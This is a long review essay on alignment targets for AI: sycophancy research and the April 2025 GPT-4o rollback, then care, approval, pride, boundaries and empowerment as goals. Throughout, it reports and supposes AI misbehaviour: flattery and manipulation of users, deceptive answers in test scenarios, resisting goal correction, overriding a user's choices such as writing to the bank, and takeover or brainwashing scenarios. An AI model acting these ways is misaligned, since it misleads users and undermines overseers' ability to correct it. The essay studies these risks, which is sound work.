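The assistant's behavior does not establish that it wanted approval. When the researchers let it reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes while planning to manipulate the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word "sycophancy" suggests a person who flatters for gain, and that researchers measure it in at least five ways.

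In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) give a reason to doubt that there is a single motive behind sycophancy. They compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The answers looked so alike that a program given only the text could tell the kinds apart just 57.8% of the time, but inside the model they were completely distinct from the fourteenth layer onwards. If sycophancy is several habits, a developer who removes one may leave the others in place. A sycophantic model would also be less likely to have a general plan to win approval by any available means.

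### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

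OpenAI first blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, published on 2 May, was more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data.

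Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests and block future releases over behaviour problems even when users' ratings were good.

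OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That measures later approval, so it would still miss mistakes that users never discovered and changes the assistant had made to their standards.

### Training a model to sound warm

Developers also train models to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer answers.

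The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Overall, warmth training added 7.43 points to the error rate. The gap in error rates grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

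Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on one test. Warm answers were shorter on average, but this explained little of the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

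No one rated any answers in this training, so rewarding approval is not the only way to make a model sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the connection from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. Training a model to sound sympathetic may therefore also teach it to tell white lies.

The experiment is weaker evidence against affection as a goal, because Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth as the degree to which a model's words lead people to think it has good intentions. That definition covers the appearance of affection, not concern for how the user fares. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but have not tested whether this preserves both warmth and honesty.

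### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

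The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts.

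Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models more and were more inclined to use them again. Training on these ratings would make the problem worse. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the conflict, who doesn't rate the replies.

A neutral, machine-like reply affected people's judgements about as much as a friendly one, and whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. A developer who removed the friendly phrases but left the agreement in place would therefore not protect users, and might make the agreement seem more impartial.

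Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after short exchanges. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that longer relationships raise a further problem, because people's preferences change and an AI they talk to every day can be one of the causes. Alignment researchers usually assume that these preferences are stable and settled before the AI arrives. Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for how well an AI behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its user.

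People form such attachments easily. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA. His secretary had watched him build it, but she still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Kirk and colleagues expect stronger attachments as assistants remember their users and do more for them. High ratings would then be hard to interpret, since they might mean that the assistant serves the user well or that the user has come to depend on it. The argument is mostly a forecast, because nearly all experiments on how people respond to computers have covered single sessions.

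### Written descriptions of good character

Developers now also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2026. Both companies want their models to show care and honesty instead of trying to please the user. An assistant that followed either document would warn the user about the weak business plan, even if that led to a bad rating.

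A document like the Model Spec affects a model only through training, instructions and tests. OpenAI's reward signals include whether an answer fits the Model Spec, and its testers look for the values described there. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic April 2025 update. OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether models met its stated goals.

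Some evidence suggests that written instructions reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of Claude 2's reward model by starting each conversation with a request for truthful answers and a promise to provide them. Answers chosen with this version were less sycophantic, but the improvement was limited. In one test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, then used each reward model to choose among its answers about misconceptions. Across all the misconceptions, the second version was only somewhat better than the ordinary one. When choosing the best of 4,096 answers about the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary version chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, whereas a perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time.

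Williams and colleagues gave one of their filters written principles for recognising harmful conversations, but it was not clearly better than the filters without them. The models that sided with Reddit users in the study by Cheng and colleagues included some from OpenAI and Anthropic, but that study doesn't test Anthropic's 2026 document. A fair test would compare two copies of a model, trained identically except for the specification, in cases where pleasing users and helping them require different answers, and none of these experiments did that.

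A specification can also require qualities that conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a warm relationship with users. Their results suggest that a developer who rewards warmth needs to reward accuracy separately.

### Would better raters solve the problem?

One could reply that these failures come from poor ratings, and that more knowledgeable and careful raters would reward honesty. Wen and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea by training models on a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness improved, and the models' mistakes misled people much less than after ordinary RLHF. The problem was therefore largely the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

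Smaller changes may also help. Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They suggest using independent raters but have not tested this. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with the 60% preference, the penalty is about 0.41, equal to the extra reward for agreeing. To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which users are mistaken and reliably detect agreement. Training for reward may also produce forms of agreement that the detector misses.

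Independent raters can still lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The people who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues did not hold those beliefs, yet they preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access, and people who could look things up would presumably do better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a rater's temporary state can bias choices in ways that a reward model then learns. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters do have an advantage over users, because the model normally has no information about them and so can't exploit a particular person's weaknesses.

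The perfect reward worked because the researchers already had the correct answers, and it did not depend on anyone's approval. No such answer exists in advance for the business plan. A better rater would have to work out what the user would approve of if fully informed, which is close to value learning.

Better rewards also may not produce the answers people like best. In the reading task, the model trained on the perfect reward gave more correct answers, but its explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. Its human approval rose less than that of the models trained to persuade. A company that chose among these models by human ratings could easily pick a more misleading one.

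## Affection and parental care as goals

Developers could try to make an AI care about people rather than reward it for pleasing them. Hibbard had this aim in 2001 and took a mother's love as his model. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the same comparison to a much wider audience in August 2025.

### Hinton's case for maternal instincts

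Hinton spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports an argument with four steps:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. A capable AI agent will soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, whatever its main goal is.
3. People who try to dominate such an AI will therefore fail.
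4. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so developers should give AI a mother's instincts.

A baby controls its mother only partly. Its crying gets her attention, but she decides what it eats and where it sleeps. The example shows that a stronger being can act for the sake of a weaker one, which is less than Hinton's word "controlled" suggests. It also doesn't rule out other approaches. People use contracts, courts and elections to control experts who know more than they do, though those experts have never been as far ahead of them as Hinton expects AI to be.

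Hinton added that most caring AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die. The bridge-building AI uses the same reasoning when it refuses to edit its own goal. A mother will refuse a pill that would end her love if she judges it by the love she has now. But an AI that cared about people in slightly the wrong way would also judge any correction by its present standards, and would resist it.

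Hinton has since repeated the proposal several times, with some reservations. In a September interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he said that people might be safer if a more intelligent AI's main concern were their wellbeing. At present, he said, its main concern is whatever goal people give it. He imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better, but it might still not care.

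In the same interview, Hinton said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but would often take control because that is how to get things done. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he asked in October whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code. He thus treats whether the instinct would last as an open problem, although his remark in Las Vegas about AI mothers had made that sound likely.

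### LeCun's fixed drives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of one he had advocated for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes LeCun's "objective-driven AI", which can pursue only the goals its designers set and must stay within fixed guardrails. Two of the guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. Others are simple rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to the instincts that animals evolved, including the instinct to care for offspring.

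The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests. Hinton thinks permanent submission will fail, while LeCun makes it a guardrail. Guardrails also work differently from goals, because a goal ranks the actions an AI could take and a guardrail removes some of them. If empathy were only a guardrail, the assistant with the business plan could not mock the user, but it would have no motive of its own to see the user do well.

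Engineers can test the rule about the knife with a camera and a sensor in the arm. They have no such test for empathy, so the AI would need a learned measure of it. A strong optimiser might satisfy that measure without being kind. Submission and empathy can also conflict. When the unwilling addict asks for his drug, the AI would have reason to order it out of submission and to refuse out of empathy, and designers would have to decide which takes priority.

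LeCun notes that parental instincts extend to other species, so that people and many animals protect helpless creatures, even ones they might otherwise eat. An AI would also have to care about a species other than its own, so this is encouraging, but only mildly, because the same people eat most of those creatures.

### Objections to an AI mother

Nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into an AI. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, argues that the metaphor hides the lack of an engineering answer. Hinton in effect replies that researchers have hardly tried, because companies put too much effort into making AI more capable and too little into making it safe. That is a fair defence of a research goal, but it doesn't help a company that has to decide this year whether its next system is safe to release.

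Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Thagard argues that a machine could at best simulate caring, with no guarantee that it would continue if its incentives changed. A machine could work reliably for people's wellbeing without hormones, but Thagard's worry about incentives remains, because good behaviour in training is weak evidence that a machine is motivated by people's wellbeing.

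In TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, Hinton says that evolution did a huge amount of work to let the baby control the mother. That work explains why the arrangement succeeds in people, and it suggests how much AI designers would have to replace. Evolved care can also be misdirected. Small birds feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because its gaping mouth and calls trigger their instinct to feed. Their care responds to signs of a hungry chick, much as Hibbard's reward responded to signs of a happy person.

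Boran also complains that the proposal is sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as natural to women. Hinton's argument doesn't need the word "maternal", since a devoted father would serve equally well as the example.

A more serious difficulty is that mothers rightly overrule their babies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton has said that "you can't fire your mother", which he meant as an advantage of a motherly AI over an AI assistant, but it is a disadvantage if the mother is wrong.

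The business plan shows how care can lead to control. Suppose the assistant thinks the business has a 20% chance of success, which would add 15 units to the user's wellbeing, and an 80% chance of failure, which would take away 10. The expected effect is 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −5. An assistant that counts only these effects will block the plan if it can, for instance by writing to the bank. If it also subtracts 6 units for the independence the user would lose if it blocked the plan, blocking is worse than letting the plan go ahead, so the assistant doesn't intervene.

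This protection depends on the numbers. If failure would mean a loss of 20 units instead of 10, the expected effect of the plan is −13, and the assistant writes to the bank after all. It also writes to the bank if the loss stays at 10 but better forecasts raise the estimated chance of failure to 95%, because the expected effect is then −8.75. A more capable assistant may therefore interfere more often with plans that are going to fail.

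Defenders of parental care as a goal can say that good parents change as their children grow. The parents of an adult son with a bad business plan usually warn him, perhaps lend him money anyway, and let him try it. But they do this because they have learned to respect him as an adult. An AI modelled only on the care of infants would lack that respect, which goes beyond the instinct that made his parents pick him up when he cried.

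### Caring as an addition to understanding

Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) gives a reason to think care might be easier to build than the objections suggest. Preference fulfilment is a drive to see other people get what they want, in the way they would like to get it. For example, Sotala has little interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he has a friend who collects them, and the thought of his friend enjoying a new one pleases him. If his friend lost interest in dolls, he would want to know.

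He suggests that the drive has two parts. The mind simulates another person to predict what they want, then attaches a reward to the thought of them getting it. People already need this simulation for ordinary cooperation. Two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would agree to, and shoppers behave as others expect for similar reasons. On this view, an AI that is good enough at following instructions already has most of what kindness requires, and designers would only need to add the reward.

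The remaining piece, the wish to please, is in dispute because an agent can predict what someone wants without it. In one of Sotala's examples, a servant who hates a despot still has to predict the despot's wishes to avoid punishment. A confidence trickster also needs an excellent model of the victim. Sotala answers that the wish to please appears early in infants, and that animals learn faster once they start trying to work out what a trainer intends. This suggests to him that the wish is simple and natural. Both cases involve brains that evolved among other animals, so they are weaker evidence about a language model.

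Preference fulfilment would avoid some of the meddling of an AI mother, because it aims at what people want instead of what would be good for them. It would not settle how the AI should respond to the business plan, since the user wants to start the business and also wants it not to fail. It also leaves open how to treat wants that the AI itself has changed, as with the reader who came to prefer short clips.

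Sotala lists further problems. People may understand one another partly because their minds are built alike, and a language model is built differently. People also sometimes override the wishes of a young child or someone who is mentally ill, by standards that vary between cultures. He worries most about whose preferences the AI would adopt. Just as a child first becomes attached to its caregivers, an AI might become attached to one person or a small group and impose their values on everyone else.

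One experiment tried to train something like the similarity between minds that Sotala describes. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues adjusted language models so that their internal activity when processing text about themselves was closer to their activity when processing similar text about others. They then asked each model where it would send a burglar looking for the room with the more expensive object, and counted an answer as deceptive if it pointed to the other room.

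| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% |

The training made the models much more honest in this test and had little effect on their general abilities. But the honest answer here helps a burglar, and someone who cared about the homeowner might well lie instead. The result therefore supports self-other overlap as a way to reduce one kind of deception, and leaves open whether it makes a model care about anyone.

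### Why a little care may not be enough

*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the hope that even a clumsy attempt would give an AI some concern for people. The hope is that such an AI, if powerful, could spare them something, since a billionth of the Milky Way's 100 billion or so stars would still be about 100 stars.

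"A little care" could mean two things. An AI might include all of human values among its goals but give them a small weight. People would then receive a small share of the resources and could use it well. Or the AI might have only some of those values, or a distorted version of them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the distorted version, which a larger share of resources would not fix. For the same reason, behaving well 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% good.

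Suppose an AI wants, among a billion other things, "free people getting what they want". Several different outcomes would fit that phrase. The AI could grant every wish within some energy budget, including somebody's wish for everyone's destruction. It could fulfil wishes for revenge as readily as wishes for love. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

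An AI's other wishes would also interfere with a wish to preserve humanity, and it would probably want to change humanity before preserving it. Similarly, people who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes as illustrations rather than predictions. The list shows that the phrase has many bad readings, but not that a trained AI would be likely to adopt one. Whether it would depends on the learner's bias, as with the smiley faces, and in the human writing a model is trained on, "free people" has its ordinary meaning far more often than one that includes worms. Their argument about power is stronger. People with partial and muddled concern for each other mostly get along, but none of them has the power to remake all the others.

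Yudkowsky and Soares grant in the supplement that designers need not list and weight every human value. Designers could in principle build an AI that tries to do what people mean, which would remove the problem of having so many values to specify. But Yudkowsky and Soares think present training methods are far too crude for this. They also consider it more important that the AI let people correct it when they find a mistake, even if the correction greatly changes what it will do.

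### Byrnes's account of social drives

Hinton names an instinct but doesn't say what a programmer should write to produce it. Steven Byrnes has worked on that question since before Hinton's talk. He studies a hypothetical "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence that learns by reinforcement in roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. Programmers would choose its reward function, and Byrnes expects most choices to produce something as ruthless as a sociopath. Not all people are like that, so he looks for the part of the brain's reward function that explains the difference.

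In 2024, Byrnes proposed a brain circuit that could produce both compassion and spite. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes four drives that would come from it. They depend on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
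|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it is good if they feel good | Approval Reward: it is good if they think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it is good if they suffer | Provocation Reward: it is good if I upset them |

The circuit is a hypothesis, and nobody has found it in a human brain. Byrnes would leave the two hostile drives out of an AI, because sympathy for a bully's victims could lead an AI to resist the bully without spite. He also sees no need for a separate drive for love, since he thinks the mechanisms behind companionable love do not differ in any interesting way from sympathy and approval.

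Sympathy Reward comes closest to a care target. Byrnes argues that, on its own, it would lead a superintelligence to force bliss on everybody, perhaps by strapping people to tables with heroin drips or by replacing them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The drive aims at pleasant feelings, and people who run their own lives produce those inefficiently. Redefining "faring well", as Lehman does with growth, could avoid this result, but according to Byrnes a programmer cannot simply write that definition into a reward function. He thinks he could specify a reward tied to people's feelings, but he doesn't know how to install something as complicated as what people would want if they knew more.

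### Approval, status and pride

Byrnes credits Approval Reward with stopping most people from forcing bliss on their friends. This drive makes people want to be liked, get credit and avoid blame. If a superintelligence had only this side of the drive, it would turn people into adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

The drive also produces pride, which works differently. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh and would love his praise. Hugh values honesty, but Alex may be sure he could get the praise by a trick. When he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad before he has done anything. The imagined Hugh plays the role of the overseer in Christiano's approval-directed agent.

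Alex's standard is also hard to tamper with. People can take pride in living up to a cartoon character or a religious figure, and they do not try to manipulate these figures into approving of them. But an imagined judge can be wrong about what is good, and nobody is there to correct it.

Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025) that ordinary training would not produce this kind of pride. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot will learn to want the engineer to notice it following the rules, but it could still break them in private. Human Approval Reward also responds to thoughts, so a person can feel ashamed of a plan nobody knows about. Programmers would need a reward function that responds to the AI's thoughts in a similar way, and Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to write one.

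Language models may be an exception, because they learn from the writing of people who have this drive. They show some of its typical behaviour, but researchers disagree about whether it will last as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to lead to AGI. The question he leaves aside is the more urgent one at present, since the most capable systems in use are language models.

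### When the approval comes

Byrnes argues that approval fails as a goal whether the AI seeks it immediately or eventually. Suppose developers ask a powerful AI for a plan to protect the world from dangerous AI. If its main goal is their immediate approval, it will be sycophantic and look for a convincing plan instead of a correct one. Experts on AI safety disagree about which plans would work, so some of them must already find wrong plans convincing. If the AI's main goal is the developers' eventual approval, it might take over the world and brainwash them.

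Training on human ratings did encourage sycophancy, but the evidence for brainwashing is much weaker. The nearest result is the assistant that learned which simulated users it could manipulate. Byrnes's claim also assumes that approval outweighs all the AI's other goals. A sycophantic AI could still do useful work where people can check the result, though he doubts that any such task would address the danger he has in mind.

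Pride does not automatically solve the problem. An AI might take pride in being helpful in the ordinary sense, and most people don't find it kind or helpful when someone keeps insisting that they are wrong. The assistant might therefore mention its doubts about the business plan once, see the user's disappointment and change the subject.

### Two routes to pride

Byrnes therefore asks what decides which qualities someone takes pride in. He illustrates two routes with the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, the people Bob admires think highly of wine, and he takes it up because their approval, real or imagined, is pleasant. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feels proud to be the kind of person he admires.

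The person-first route looks easier to engineer because developers can choose whose approval the AI seeks, but they have less control over what it learns about winning that approval. If they choose Hugh, the AI could learn to value his approval rather than honesty, since he may have approved on some occasions that didn't involve honesty. The agent that could have learned either "get the coin" or "go right" faced the same ambiguity. Byrnes also expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest, because the other person reacts to how the AI comes across. Developers could try to lock in the AI's motives before it discovers deception, but he doubts that it would learn sincerity first.

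Byrnes has more hope for a desire-first route to honesty, which starts with an AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. Those desires alone don't make anyone safer, since any capable agent wants to be well informed and may still lie to others. But in some people, the love of understanding seems to grow into pride in being clear and truthful, even when this annoys others. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way.

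His evidence is mostly introspection about one person, and he admits he is unsure how the mechanism works. He also concedes that the scheme looks convoluted and that he may like it partly because it resembles him. But unlike Hinton's proposal, his scheme starts from a desire that programmers might be able to specify.

### Power and the balance of motives

Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to explore the worry that human honesty might depend on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could plan so well that discovery would be unthinkable, and then nothing would deter it. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by openly disagreeing with them, so pride in being honest explains his behaviour better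 than fear of discovery does. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

Another worry is that sympathy would slowly override pride. An AI that wants both to maximise pleasure and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until people accepted a future of drugged bliss. The optimist answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He adds that very strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and very weak sympathy has no effect, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding the other motives.

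Even the pessimist accepts this as only a rough argument, and a simple example shows one way it could fail. Suppose an AI adds up the pleasure it can cause and subtracts 100 points of shame for forcing bliss on people. It refrains while force would add only 10 points of pleasure, but goes ahead once force would add 1,000. So a balance that is safe in a weak system can fail in a stronger one, unless shame grows with power or works as a veto.

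### Which beings would count

An AI moved by sympathy must also recognise whom to feel sympathy for. Otherwise, it might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources that people need. Byrnes thinks that humans start from inborn detectors for faces, gaits, speech and soft touch. These reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, while individuals and cultures differ on whether they feel sympathy for flies.

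People's motives also affect which beings they care about. Someone who has never thought about bees may come to care about them after reading an essay, or because their friends do. Suffering is unpleasant to witness, so people have an incentive to avoid caring about those who suffer, and an AI with Sympathy Reward might have the same incentive.

Byrnes would use standard machine-learning detectors for human faces and speech, and tune the AI to care about people rather than animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, which he thinks people mostly do when it requires no sacrifice. This would do little to protect farm animals, because treating them well does require some sacrifice. The detectors also raise a problem from the dispute with Hibbard again, since a recording of a human voice or a doll's face could trigger them.

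### Two dilemmas, and a preference for truth

Byrnes struggled to resolve two further problems, which would affect almost any attempt to teach an AI good motives. Suppose some system labels what is good or honest, and these labels shape what the AI wants. If the AI keeps learning from the labels, new technology will eventually create cases where they no longer match what people meant, and Goodhart's law will apply. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did.

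The other dilemma concerns values. If designers fix some of an AI's values, such as the view that torture is bad, they prevent moral growth and may build an AI that fails when the world changes. If they fix none, they can't predict what the AI will want. Byrnes notes that humanity faces both dilemmas even without AI. He leans towards letting the AI keep learning and leaving its values open, which is how people already live. He trusts that it would use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

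These difficulties lead Byrnes to prefer an AI whose main motive is to find the truth and share it, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found. Because it would mainly give advice and people would still decide, its idea of a good future could be somewhat worse than that of an AI acting on its own, which could build whatever it liked and so would need an almost perfect one. Byrnes expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

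His preference depends on an extreme scenario. He assumes that one group already has a powerful brain-like AI, that others will have one within a year or two, and that attempts to halt development have failed. Developers of ordinary assistants have more time and can combine motives more gradually. He also doesn't give up care altogether, because without some human-like social drives, the truth-seeking AI might leave out the consequences that people mind most.

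Such an assistant would tell the user that the business will probably fail, and would keep saying so after the user had stopped enjoying the conversation. It would not write to the bank if it cared more about explaining the danger than about preventing it. Byrnes acknowledges that this balance is delicate, because an AI that cares too much about the future will act on its own, while one that cares too little won't work on the problems that matter. The assistant might also become persuasive enough to talk the user into anything, and then leaving the decision to the user would give little protection.

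## Respect for people's choices as a goal

An AI that cares about people may overrule them for their own good. Giving it the goal of respect should prevent this, since respect means keeping people's choices their own. But engineers can't build in that goal until they can say what makes a choice someone's own. One proposal is to define a boundary around each person that the AI must not violate. Another is to measure how many different futures a person can bring about and have the AI keep that number high.

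### A boundary around a person

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary mathematically, in a way that covers cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. He splits the world into the inside of a living system, the environment, and a boundary between them. The environment affects the inside through the passive part of the boundary, and the inside affects the environment through the active part. In a person, the passive part is roughly the senses, and the active part is speech and movement.

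Infiltration is information that gets in without passing through the passive part. At each moment it equals

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where V is the inside, A the active part, P the passive part and E the environment, and a prime marks the next moment. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin. If a person has already seen the result, it is in P, so their next thoughts reveal nothing further about the coin and infiltration is 0. If an electrode writes the result directly into their brain, infiltration is 1 bit. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, and a perfect boundary has neither.

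Critch thinks boundaries are a better basis for agreement than most preferences, because they depend on facts about information and causes, which different observers can check. He suspects that living systems that interact a lot tend to develop standard rules for respecting boundaries, though he labels this speculation. His example from human society is the Belmont Report, an American code for research on human subjects, which requires science, a powerful non-human institution, to respect people's autonomy.

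Some boundary crossings are harmless. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. If the first opens its membrane in a way that lets the second decide whether to do the same, it crosses the second's boundary without violating it, because the exchange follows the second's own decision rule. Similarly, a surgeon who operates with a patient's consent crosses the patient's boundary without violating it.

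This definition would count drugs and brain implants as infiltration, and these are among the worst things a powerful AI could do to someone. It protects much less against lies, because they reach a person through the senses. An honest report on the business plan and a flattering one both have an infiltration of 0. The test of consent doesn't distinguish them either. A decision rule only describes how a person actually responds to what they perceive, so the fraud victim who transfers their savings has still followed their decision rule.

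The formula also uses the complete state of the world, which no machine could record, so engineers would have to approximate it. And they would have to choose which boundaries count, since a family or a company can have one as well as a person. It isn't obvious whether a person's boundary includes their bank account.

### Counting the futures a person can choose

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. In a situation s it is

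max I(actions ; resulting state | s),

where the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a certain result, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can walk into any of 8 rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a locked door leaves only 2 rooms, they have log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and an assistant that unlocks the door gives them back 2 bits without knowing which room they want.

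Empowerment measures control rather than access. If a faulty powered wheelchair takes its user to one of the 8 rooms at random, whichever button they press, they can end up in any room, but their empowerment is 0.

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that much of what people value, even fun, derives from empowerment, with sexual attraction as the main exception in adults. If so, designers could have an AI maximise people's empowerment and leave out most of the long list of human values.

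### Experiments with empowering assistants

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with guessing what a person wants. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks surrounded a person on all four sides, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements always succeeded when it had two possible goals to choose from and one was right, and the person took 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't among the options, it succeeded 55% of the time. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps.

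The goal-inferring assistant failed by moving a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so it never corrected its mistake. The empowering assistant could not misjudge the person's goal because it did not try to infer one.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot. Calculating empowerment took too long, so they rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of places the craft could reach in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the extra reward. The first copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the craft. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach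 more places than one on the ground.

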